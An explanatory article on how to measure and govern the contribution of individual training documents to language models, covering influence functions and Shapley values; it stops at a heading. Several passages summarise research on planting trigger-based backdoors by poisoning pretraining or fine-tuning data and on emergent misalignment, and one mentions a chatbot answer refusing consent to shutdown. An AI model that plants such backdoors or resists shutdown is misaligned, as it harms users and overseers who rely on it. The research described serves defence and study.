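# Valuing and Governing Training Data When a Few Documents Dominate Model Behavior

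## What does it mean for a document to contribute to a model?

Training data valuation is the attempt to measure how much individual pieces of data matter to a machine learning model. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the data is mostly text, including web pages, books, articles and computer code. People wrote most of it, usually without knowing that a company would train a model on it. Authors and publishers now want payment, legislators have begun to require disclosure, and developers want to know which text is worth training on. All of them need some way to tell how a given document affected the model. Here, a document is one unit of training text, such as a web page, an article or a code file, though researchers often work with fixed-length stretches of text called sequences.

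### How a model absorbs text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given the start of a text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program takes a batch of documents, checks how badly the model predicted each next token, and combines the errors into a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which lists how the loss would change with each parameter. The program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch.

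Developers train models in stages. They start with pretraining, which uses by far the most data and can involve trillions of tokens of general text. They then fine-tune the model on much smaller sets of documents chosen to shape specific behavior, such as following instructions or declining dangerous requests.

This procedure doesn't record each document's effect separately. An article about the moon changes the same parameters as a recipe or a court ruling, and all their changes are added together. The size of each change depends on the parameters' values when the model trains on the article. If the model already predicts the text well, the change is small. Later documents may reinforce the change or undo it.

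*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) describes a method that trains different pieces of a model on different parts of the data, so that switching off one piece removes the influence of its data. Even with this separation, some outputs had no single source. Ordinary language models are not divided this way.

### Removing, reweighting, replacing

A document's contribution to a model has to be defined by comparing the model with one trained on different data. That other model could be trained without the document, with the document given more or less weight (for instance, by including it twice), or with other text in its place. A developer with a fixed training budget will often substitute other text after dropping a source.

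A document's measured contribution can differ greatly depending on whether the document is removed, repeated or replaced. Suppose a model is just the average of ten numbers, the average is 5, and one of the numbers is 14. Removing the 14 lowers the average to 4, counting it twice raises the average to about 5.8, and replacing it with another 14 leaves the average unchanged.

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) write out the same three comparisons for a real model. Let $f$ be any measurement on the model and $\theta$ its trained parameters.

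- Removing document $z$: the quantity is $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$, taken over the randomness of training, where $\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters from training without $z$.
- Reweighting $z$: the quantity is the rate of change $\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)/\partial \varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$, where the document has weight $1+\varepsilon$.
- Replacing part of the mixture: the quantity is $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$, where $w$ and $w'$ are the old and new mixtures of text.

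They argue that an estimate of the effect of upweighting, removing or replacing a document does not justify conclusions about the other two actions. For example, suppose a document is the only source of some fact, and the model has already learned that fact thoroughly. Giving the document extra weight would change almost nothing, so the rate of change is close to zero, but removing the document would delete the fact. The effect of replacing it also depends on how good the substitute is, which the other two comparisons don't take into account.

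Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, using image classifiers small enough for direct computation. They ranked training images by the effect of removing each one and again by the effect of giving each one extra weight, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On a simple classifier of clothing pictures, tau was 0.980 when the extra weight was tiny and 0.771 when it was ten thousand times larger. The overlap between the two top-5% groups fell further, from 94% to 59%, and the top of the list is what matters if a few documents dominate. The researchers could compute this classifier's single optimum almost exactly, so poor approximation can't explain the gap.

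On a small neural network for photographs, tau was near zero. That result is somewhat suspect, because the two measures agreed on the direction of an image's effect only 5 to 11% of the time, when chance alone would give about 50%. This suggests that something disturbed both measurements, perhaps the additional training they both involve, rather than that the two rankings are unrelated. Neither figure can be assumed to hold for language models.

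Defining "the effect of this document" also requires choosing which behavior to measure and which model to ask about. When Li and colleagues measured the classifier's raw score for an answer instead of its loss, and changed nothing else, tau between the two rankings was only 0.408. The choice of model matters because two training runs on identical data give different models, since the starting parameters and the order of the documents vary by chance. *MAGIC* (2025) therefore distinguishes the average effect of data over many possible runs from its effect on one specific model. An author whose book was used to train a commercial chatbot presumably cares about that specific model.

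### Causes and citations

The word "attribution" has two meanings, and the difference matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to use attribution to pay authors. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. A corroborative attribution is a source that supports the answer, such as an astronomy page. The page need not have been in the training data, and it would support the same answer from a different model equally well. A contributive attribution is a training document that helped cause the answer. Under one of the paper's definitions, a document qualifies if the model trained without it would have replied "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it would have replied "3,475,000 meters", which is the same claim in other units.

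The links under a search-enabled chatbot's answer are corroborative. The system retrieves web pages when a user asks a question and attaches links to passages that support its statements. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026) reports that Claude splits retrieved material into chunks, gives each an identifier, and cites the identifiers of the chunks that back a claim. It also cites a study by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models had no attribution. When present, the links let readers check a claim and give its source some credit, but they don't show which pretraining documents enabled the model to write the answer.

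The documents that support a model's statement are not always the ones that caused it. *ContextCite* (2024), which deals with text supplied alongside a question, considers a model that misreads one of its sources. A search for supporting passages may find nothing, because the statement is false, while a search for causes would find the misread passage. Matlin and colleagues point to research on the origins of factual answers, where some influential training examples did not contain the fact in question but taught the model more general associations about the people, places and relations involved. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, note that similarity between an output and a document does not show that the model relied on that document, and that a document that influenced the output may look unrelated to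 it.

### Putting a number on it

To get from effect to value, someone has to decide what counts as a good model. The utility function records that decision. In *Data Banzhaf* (2022) it has the form $U(S) = \mathrm{acc}(\mathcal{A}(S))$: take a set of documents $S$, run the training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ on it, and score the resulting model, for example by its accuracy on questions held back from training. The leave-one-out value of document $i$ in a full training set $D$ is then

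$$U(D) - U(D \setminus \{i\}),$$

the performance lost when $i$ alone goes missing. If accuracy is 90.0% with the document and 89.9% without it, the value is 0.1 percentage points. A document full of errors can have a negative value.

A document's value depends on the dataset, the training algorithm and the score used to measure performance. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) points out that a value computed within one dataset may not make sense in another. Duplicates cause a more immediate problem. If a thousand websites carry the same article, deleting one copy has almost no effect on the model, so each copy has a leave-one-out value of about zero, even if deleting all thousand would noticeably hurt performance. The Shapley value, which averages a document's contribution over every order in which the documents could be added, is the best-known attempt to share credit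 more fairly.

Leave-one-out values also require a fresh training run for every document, which is hopeless for a large model. The influence function is a shortcut that needs no retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into modern machine learning from statistics. It starts from the reweighting question: if document $z$ had slightly more weight, how would the trained model shift? In the notation of Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the influence of $z$ on a behavior $f$ is

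$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^\top \, \mathbf{H}^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta^\star).$$

- $\theta^\star$ stands for the trained parameters, which the theory assumes to be the ones with the lowest possible average loss over all $N$ training documents.
- $\mathcal{L}(z, \theta^\star)$ is the model's loss on document $z$, and $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is its gradient. With the minus sign in front, it gives the direction in which $z$ pulls the parameters.
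- $\mathbf{H}$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, $\mathbf{H}^{-1}$, shrinks a pull that the other documents strongly resist and enlarges one that they hardly resist.
- $f$ is the behavior of interest, such as the log-probability of a certain answer, and $\nabla_\theta f$ shows how it responds to each parameter. The symbol $\top$ turns this list on its side so that the whole product comes out as one number.

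Multiplying the result by $1/N$ estimates the effect of adding a copy of $z$, and multiplying by $-1/N$ estimates the effect of removing it. In the toy case of the ten numbers, with half the squared error as the loss, the influence of the 14 on the average is 9, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.9 from adding a copy and a fall of 0.9 from removing it. The true changes were a rise of about 0.8 and a fall of 1.0, because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line.

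The linear approximation works well for simple models. Koh and Liang took a handwritten digit that their classifier got wrong, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model with each image removed in turn. For logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, the predicted and actual effects matched closely. Large neural networks break the theory's assumptions, because many different parameter settings can fit the data equally well and developers stop training before reaching any of them. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that influence estimates for neural networks matched the results of retraining poorly, but matched quite well the effect of changing one document's weight while a penalty keeps the parameters and the model's other predictions near where they already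 were.

Grosse and colleagues adopted that narrower target. They replaced $\mathbf{H}$ with an approximation that is always invertible and applied the method to pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. They checked their estimates against that target and left open how well it reflects actual training. A high score is therefore evidence about the effect of a small local change to a finished model, but it doesn't establish what the model would have been like without the document.

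Results on language models are mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reported poor performance in most settings, partly because a model's parameters can change without its behavior changing. Tests on fine-tuning data look better, at least for groups of documents. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on sets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice. Removing the examples with the highest influence scores and retraining substantially weakened the unwanted trait. In the 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues, 500 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples taught a model to give wrong answers when a trigger phrase appeared. Removing the top-scoring tenth of examples under one gradient-based method cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, while three rival methods left it almost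 unchanged.

Scores for individual documents can't always be added together. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for estimating such scores, relies on the assumption that removing a group of documents has roughly the sum of their separate effects. This assumption fails badly for a thousand copies of one article. Removing any single copy has almost no effect because the others remain, so the separate effects add up to about zero, even though removing all the copies could change the model substantially.

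### Four quantities that debates run together

Suppose a model's training data includes two documents. One is an encyclopedia article about the moon. Volunteers wrote it under an open license that requires credit, and copies appear on a thousand websites. The other is the repair manual for a discontinued industrial pump. A salaried engineer wrote it, the manufacturer holds the copyright, and only one scan of it is online.

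| Quantity | Encyclopedia article | Pump manual |
|---|---|---|
| Causal influence: how the model's behavior depends on the document | Near zero for any one copy, possibly large for all copies together | Large for questions about this pump, negligible elsewhere |
| Value for a stated purpose | Useful for a general-knowledge chatbot, close to useless for a repair assistant | The reverse |
| Cost of replacing it | Low, since many other texts give the same facts | High, since someone would have to find a pump, take it apart and write the instructions again |
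| What its author is owed | Credit under the license, perhaps no money | Perhaps a fee to the manufacturer, depending on the law and any contract; the engineer may have no claim |

The first row is a fact about a model and a training process, but, as the copies show, only once someone has specified a change to the data. The second also depends on a purpose and on timing. Matlin and colleagues argue that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it, while data that has done little so far may become useful later. Replacement cost depends on what other text exists and what it would take to write more. It limits what a well-informed buyer would pay, and it can be high even for a document that hardly any user's question will ever involve.

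What an author is owed is a separate question that depends on consent, copyright, contracts and bargaining power, and measuring the other three cannot settle it. Matlin and colleagues state explicitly that a measured contribution never confers permission to train on contested data. A developer may also owe money for a document that changed nothing, if a contract sets a fee for access. Wührl and colleagues treat the terms of attribution as a matter for negotiation among creators, users, publishers, platforms and AI companies, and observe that blanket licenses could meet some creators' financial interests without fine-grained attribution.

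## Do a few documents really dominate a model's behavior?

The manual for the discontinued pump presumably accounts for most of what a model can answer about that pump. The broader claim that a few documents shape much of a model's behavior is harder to assess because it can mean several things. A few documents might be enough to produce a behavior, the behavior might disappear if a developer left them out, or they might hold most of the total influence on it. One of these can be true without the others. If training on any 300 of 6,000 similar documents would produce the same habit, a few documents are enough, but a developer could delete any 300 and the habit would remain.

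### Heavy tails and small effects

Grosse and colleagues ran an early large study of how influence spreads across pretraining data. They used four pretrained models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and a varied set of answers. Some answers were simple completions, such as the name of the first US president. In another, a chatbot refused to consent to a shutdown. For each answer, they estimated the influence of millions of 512-token sequences from the pretraining data.

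The scores had a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large values made up much of the total. Grosse and colleagues took the top 500 of about 5 million scores and found that a power law fitted them best for most answers. In a power law, an exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly large values become rare. The mean is infinite when $\alpha$ is less than 2, and the variance is infinite when $\alpha$ is less than 3. For three of the answers $\alpha$ was 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57, so the fitted distribution had a finite mean but an infinite variance. With such a tail, even a sample of millions of documents is a poor guide to the largest influence in the whole corpus. The researchers could search only a fraction of the corpus, and thought they had probably missed sequences more influential than any they found.

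On the 22-billion-parameter model, the researchers also added up all the positive scores for each answer. The top 1% of scanned sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of that total, depending on the answer. For comparison, the top 1% would account for about 7% if the scores followed a bell curve centered on zero. The lowest observed share is less than twice that, and the highest is more than seven times it. The researchers called their measure very crude because it ignores negative influence, and they suspected that it understates the concentration. Still, 1% is a lot of text, amounting to 50,000 sequences in a scan of 5 million.

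Individual sequences had small effects. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. No sequence had an influence above 1 on any of the eight answers the researchers plotted, and values above 0.1 were rare. Suppose a model without the relevant training would give some answer one time in a million. A document with an influence of 0.1 would raise that chance to about one in 905,000, and 138 such documents would make the answer nearly certain if their effects simply added up. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the answers they examined drew on many training examples and that no single sequence dominated.

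That conclusion depends on the assumption that effects add up, and the study's check on memorization shows where it can mislead. The researchers looked for the sequences that most influenced six famous passages the model could recite. The top results always contained the exact passage, but for the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the highest score was only 0.009. The model surely learned that sentence from texts that quote it, but as with the article on a thousand websites, a single copy has little effect. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the behavior has thousands of unrelated sources.

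Model size also affected which text was influential. In the example of the chatbot that refused a shutdown, the smallest model's top sequences only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". The 52-billion-parameter model's top sequences included a science-fiction scene with a ship's lonely computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Many documents can contribute to a theme that broad.

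Even for plain facts, the influential text is often unexpected. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a search for the sources of factual answers in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its method can score all 365 million passages in the pretraining set without first selecting candidates by shared words. Influential text may teach general associations without stating the fact itself, as Matlin and colleagues noted, so a model may not have learned a fact from the few pages that state it.

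Reasoning seems to depend on single documents even less. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on how models of 7 and 35 billion parameters answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. Individual documents had much less influence on the reasoning answers than on the factual ones. In three of four cases, documents that helped with one problem also tended to help with others of the same mathematical type, as one would expect if the model learns a procedure from many worked examples instead of retrieving a particular solution.

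### Rare cases that rest on one example

The clearest evidence that one training example can decide an outcome comes from image recognition. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured how much less likely a classifier is to label a test image correctly when a certain training image is missing. To avoid retraining for every image, they trained 2,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, each on a random 70% of the training images. For each image, they then compared the classifiers that had trained on it with those that had not. This measures a slightly different quantity, because it averages over smaller training sets, but the estimates come from real training runs and don't need the approximations behind influence functions.

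They searched for pairs in which a training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. The classifiers also had to have memorized the training image, meaning that they were much less likely to label it correctly if they hadn't trained on it. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. Of those test images, 1,298 had only one such training image. In most pairs the two images looked alike, as one would expect if both showed an unusual variety of some object that appeared only once in the training set.

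Feldman had earlier proposed a theory that predicts this. Much real data consists of rare cases, and a learning algorithm with only one example of a kind can't distinguish a useful rarity from a labeling mistake. It has to memorize both to do well on rare cases. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had high memorization scores. Removing them all lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by 2.6 points. As a group, the memorized images therefore contributed somewhat more to accuracy than random images did, and a few were decisive for particular test images, but most of the classifier's accuracy did not depend on them.

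The pump manual is a plausible counterpart in text, because hardly anything else in the corpus would help with a question about that pump. But this is an analogy from photographs to language, and there are more ways to fill in missing information in text. For example, a manual for a similar pump might answer half the question.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

The best-known evidence that a small set of documents can shape a model's behavior comes from poisoning experiments, in which researchers add documents to the training data to give a model an unwanted behavior. These experiments are useful for valuation because the researchers know exactly which documents taught the behavior and can train comparison models without them.

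In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The models did not learn the behavior from 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

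Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data, so a larger training set would dilute the attack. In this study, the attack's success depended on the number of malicious documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar behavior, so the effect may not last.

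The jump between 100 and 250 documents makes it hard to value each document individually. If 250 reliably produce the behavior, 249 would almost certainly do so too, so the leave-one-out value of each document is close to zero. Yet the behavior would not exist if all 250 were removed. No single document dominates in this experiment, even though it is the standard example of a few documents with an outsized effect.

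The result also has a limited scope. Anthropic, the developer of Claude and a partner in the study, described the behaviors as simple and low-stakes. It said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviors, which earlier research had found harder to instill. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behavior in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They found that 250 documents had no effect on models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters after the later stages of training. In the 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents produced the behavior on only 1.4% of test prompts. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small ones are imprecise, but 250 documents are clearly not enough in every case.

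Someone wrote all 250 poisoned documents to teach the model the same response, which presumably nothing else in the corpus taught or contradicted. A blogger's 250 posts about gardening, by contrast, overlap and compete with millions of other pages on the subject. The poisoning results show how little text a model needs to learn something new and simple, but they are much weaker evidence of how far an existing ability depends on any particular 250 pages.

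### Habits from small fine-tuning sets

Fine-tuning sets are small, so each example is more likely to affect the model's behavior. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied whether some bad examples do more of this damage than others. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of harmful career advice, asked it 44 test questions ten times each, and had another model grade the answers. They then estimated how much each example influenced the misaligned answers, removed different parts of the data, and trained the model again twelve times on each filtered set.

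| Training examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 | about 45% |
| All except a random 20% | about 45% |
| All except the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| All except the least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| A random 5% (about 295 examples) | about 45% or slightly more |
| 5% chosen by score | from about 20% to 60%, depending on the choice |

About 295 examples were enough for the full effect, but removing the 1,180 most influential ones reduced it by only 5 percentage points. The examples did differ, as the last row shows, but they were largely interchangeable, so the remaining ones could replace those removed. Training on only 1% of the data, 59 examples, did not cause much misalignment unless the researchers repeated the examples many times. Removal worked much better for Kowal and colleagues, but half of their examples were harmless, so removal could leave mostly good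 data, whereas every example here was bad.

The fourth row is odd because the least influential examples also contain harmful advice. A model trained on them alone becomes misaligned, but including them in the full set lowered the misalignment rate. Whether such an example makes the model better or worse therefore depends on the other examples in the training set.

Nor do different models respond to the same examples. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from one model helped to filter data for another, but worked best on the model that had produced them. Other research suggests that the whole phenomenon is delicate:

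- *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the examples, while keeping their content, can greatly change how strongly they misalign a model.
- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports high sensitivity to seemingly minor properties of the training data.
- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and found that stopping the training earlier usually prevented it.

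Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, saw misalignment in every model they tested, from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Differences in training data or in how the studies measured misalignment may explain the disagreement. Either way, a count of examples that holds for one model and dataset may not hold for another.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives the most extreme demonstration that a small set's effect depends on the rest of the data. It builds on an earlier finding that fine-tuning a model on 208 outdated names for American birds could make it adopt a broad nineteenth-century persona. The researchers wrote such names into 600 training examples, each answering a user called Michael. Trained on these alone, a model with 8 billion parameters showed the persona in only 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which users with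 other names received modern bird names, the rate rose to 71.9%, while answers to other users stayed mostly normal.

In another experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model fine-tuned only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time. More training steps on the original 5,000 lists didn't produce the effect, and twenty times as many lists from the German-speaking model raised the rate to 4% at most.

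Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on a simple regression in which the strength of the trait is $w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{name}}$. The first weight applies when the user asks for numbers and the second when the user is Michael. Both conditions hold in all of the original 5,000 lists, so the data determine only the sum of the weights, and the penalty that keeps weights small favors attributing the trait to the task. The model then associates German with number lists and doesn't show the trait when Michael asks an ordinary question. The additional lists have the task without the name or the trait. They push $w_{\text{task}}$ toward zero, so $w_{\text{name}}$ must account for the trait, and it applies to any question from Michael.

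The 100,000 ordinary lists contain no German behavior, but the 5,000 have no effect without them. Any claim about which documents caused the German answers must therefore account for both groups. There was also a minimum size. With 100 outdated bird names instead of 600, and the same total number of examples, a 4-billion-parameter model showed the persona in only 7.7% of its answers.

These results also depend on pretraining. A list of birds doesn't show how people wrote in the nineteenth century, so the model must have learned that from earlier text. Paulo and colleagues mention a similar explanation of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona that the model had already acquired. On this account, a few hundred examples select a behavior that a much larger body of pretraining text made available. When an experiment varies only the fine-tuning data, the whole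 effect appears to come from those few hundred examples.

### Comparing a small set with chance

Any dataset has a most influential 1%, so a search for the documents with the largest effect will find some even if nothing about the data is unusual. The result looks impressive because the search picks the most extreme of an enormous number of possible sets of documents.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, developed a way to correct for this in linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight-line relation to data. Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimate from all $N$ data points, $\hat\theta_{-S}$ the estimate without a set $S$, and $\phi$ the quantity of interest, such as one coefficient. The most influential set of size $k$ is the one with the largest

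$$\Delta(S) = \phi(\hat\theta) - \phi(\hat\theta_{-S}).$$

For the coefficients themselves, they derive an exact formula that avoids refitting the regression for each candidate set:

$$\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{-S} = \left(\mathbf{X}_{-S}^\top \mathbf{X}_{-S} + \lambda \mathbf{I}\right)^{-1} \mathbf{X}_S^\top \mathbf{r}_S.$$

Here $\mathbf{X}_S$ holds the input values of the points in $S$, $\mathbf{X}_{-S}$ those of all other points, and $\mathbf{r}_S$ the full regression's errors on $S$. The optional penalty $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients small. A set has a large effect if its points have unusual inputs and large errors that shift the estimate in the same direction, and if the remaining data constrain the estimate only weakly.

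The test compares the observed maximum with the maxima that ordinary variation would produce:

1. Choose the right family of distributions for a maximum. If the set has a fixed size and the data have heavy tails, this is the Fréchet distribution, which allows extremely large values. If the tails are light, or the set grows along with the dataset but more slowly, it is the better-behaved Gumbel distribution.
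2. Set the suspected points aside, divide the rest of the data into blocks, and find the most influential set in each block. Fit the chosen distribution to these maxima. For the Gumbel distribution, adjust for the fact that a block is smaller than the full dataset and so tends to have a smaller maximum.
3. Calculate how likely a maximum at least as large as the observed one would be under the fitted distribution. A very low probability means that the set has more influence than chance would explain.

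The results can be counterintuitive. Economists had reported that rugged terrain, which is usually associated with lower incomes, is associated with higher incomes in Africa. The Seychelles alone had far more influence on this estimate than chance would produce. The Seychelles and Lesotho together did not have excessive influence ($p = 0.216$), because their combined effect was smaller and the most influential pair tends to have more influence than the most influential single point. In a dataset of 32,561 people's incomes, removing the right 325 people could raise the estimated advantage of being male from 0.062 to 0.099, or lower it to 0.021. Neither change was excessive for the most influential 1%. In data on law students, removing 77 points could reverse the sign of a coefficient, but this was within the expected range. A group of 17 had excessive influence even though its effect was much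 smaller.

In the income example, a group of 1% of the data changed an estimate by more than half in either direction, and this was not abnormal. The 12% to 52% that Grosse and colleagues found for their top 1% would need a similar comparison before anyone could call it excessive. With a power-law tail, we should expect very large maximum values.

Konrad and Kuschnig's proofs cover only linear regression, with or without the penalty, and assume that inputs and errors are independent. They leave other kinds of model to future work. A researcher could imitate the procedure for a language model by finding the most influential documents in each block of the corpus, but would have no theorem establishing which distribution the maxima should follow, and the influence estimates would contain errors of their own. Paulo and colleagues use a simpler control, removing examples at random. This establishes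 that the high-scoring examples matter more than average ones, but not that they matter more than the top fifth of any such dataset would.

### Broad abilities

General skill with language appears to respond to training data quite differently from a single planted behavior. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on text of which a controlled share $\varepsilon$ was corrupted, and compared them with matching models that had trained on clean text. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law,

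$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depended on the model's size and on how long it had trained. If $a$ were 1, for example, cutting the share of bad text by a factor of a thousand would also cut the damage by a factor of a thousand. On such a curve, a few hundred documents among billions of tokens would hardly register.

The exponent was not a whole number, which surprised the researchers. In a smooth model, the damage should grow with $\varepsilon^2$, because a small share of bad text moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the loss near the minimum of a smooth curve rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues proved that smoothness allows only whole-number powers. They then built a simplified regression model that does produce fractional powers. Its data is heavy-tailed, so rare examples carry much of the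 useful signal, and a learner that keeps more of this signal also admits more of the corruption. They hypothesize that a similar mechanism operates in language models. If they are right, rare examples matter for general performance, but as a large class rather than as a handful of documents.

These experiments separate the share of bad documents from their number less cleanly than the poisoning study did, because each comparison fixed the total amount of text, so doubling the share also doubled the number. Hu and colleagues also found that even when they used 0.1% of the pretraining text to plant a behavior, the models' average scores on five general benchmarks stayed within one point of those of clean models.

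How far a few documents can dominate a behavior therefore depends mostly on how much other text affects it. A model's response to an unusual phrase can come from a few hundred documents, and its knowledge of an obscure machine may come from just one. A few hundred fine-tuning examples can produce a disposition such as giving harmful advice, but many different sets of examples would often have the same effect, and much of what the model draws on comes from its earlier training. The evidence suggests that writing, reasoning and general knowledge depend on very large numbers of documents with small, overlapping effects. This evidence is less direct than the evidence for planted behaviors, because none of these studies pretrained a large model again without its most influential ordinary documents to see what it would lose.

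## How does the Shapley value credit a document?

Leave-one-out values can miss documents that matter jointly, such as the thousand copies of one article or the 250 poisoned documents. They can also assign too much credit in total. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a group that produces 1 if everyone takes part and 0 if anyone is missing. Removing any member loses the whole amount, so each member has a leave-one-out value of 1, and together these values exceed what the group produces.

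Cooperative game theory studies how players who produce something together might divide it. Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the resulting rise in output. That credit depends on the order in which they join, so Shapley averaged each player's credit over every possible order.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, applied the Shapley value to machine learning. The players are pieces of training data, and the output is the trained model's performance. A player can be a single document or everything one owner supplied. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) developed the same idea in parallel and suggested using it to distribute profits among data contributors.

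### Averaging over every order

Let $D$ be a training set of $n$ documents and $U$ the utility function. For an order $\pi$, let $P_i^\pi$ be the documents that come before document $i$. The Shapley value of $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[\,U(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - U(P_i^\pi)\,\right].$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$, the gain in performance from adding $i$ to the documents already there. The sum runs over all $n!$ orders, which are used only for averaging and are unrelated to the order in which a training program reads the documents. Each $U(S)$ is the score of a separate model trained only on $S$, and $n$ documents have $2^n$ subsets, so researchers can calculate exact values only for very small sets and must otherwise approximate them.

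Many orders put the same documents in front of $i$. Grouping them gives an equivalent formula over subsets:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[\,U(S\cup\{i\}) - U(S)\,\right].$$

The Shapley value credits a document by averaging its marginal contribution to subsets of the other documents. It first averages over all subsets of the same size, then over the sizes, from none of the other documents to all of them. In a corpus of ten million documents, the average effect of adding a document to ten others therefore counts as much as the effect of adding it to all the others.

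### Two copies and a rare complement

Suppose a developer is building an assistant for pump repair and has three documents. A and A′ are copies of the same chapter on how to repair pumps. C is a table of part codes for one discontinued model, which is useless to a reader who doesn't know how to repair a pump. The assistant scores 60 on a test if it trained on A, A′ or both. It scores 0 with C alone, and 100 with C and at least one copy of the chapter. There are six orders of arrival:

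| Order | Credit to A | Credit to A′ | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, A′ | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A′, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A′, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, A′ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A′, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 36.7 | 36.7 | 26.7 |

The leave-one-out values are 0, 0 and 40, which leaves 60 of the 100 points uncredited. The Shapley values add up to 100, apart from rounding. C receives less than 40 because it adds nothing in the two orders where it is added first. In those orders, the next copy of the chapter gets credited with all 100 points, including the 40 that require both documents.

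Without A′, the values would be 80 for A and 20 for C. The extra copy doesn't improve the assistant, but it lowers A's value to 36.7 and raises C's to 26.7. The developer needs C as much as before, but C's value rises because a second copy makes it more likely that some version of the chapter arrives before C.

Ghorbani and Zou also tested whether such averages are useful. They mislabeled some examples in three small datasets, estimated the value of every example, and inspected the examples from the least valuable upward. Ranking by Shapley value took the fewest inspections to find the mislabeled examples. Leave-one-out values worked reasonably well for one simple classifier but about as poorly as random inspection for the other two models. In another test, they valued the patient records supplied by each of 22 British health centers. The Nottingham center's records had a clearly negative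 value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham hardly differed in age, which they suspected misled the model.

### Four axioms

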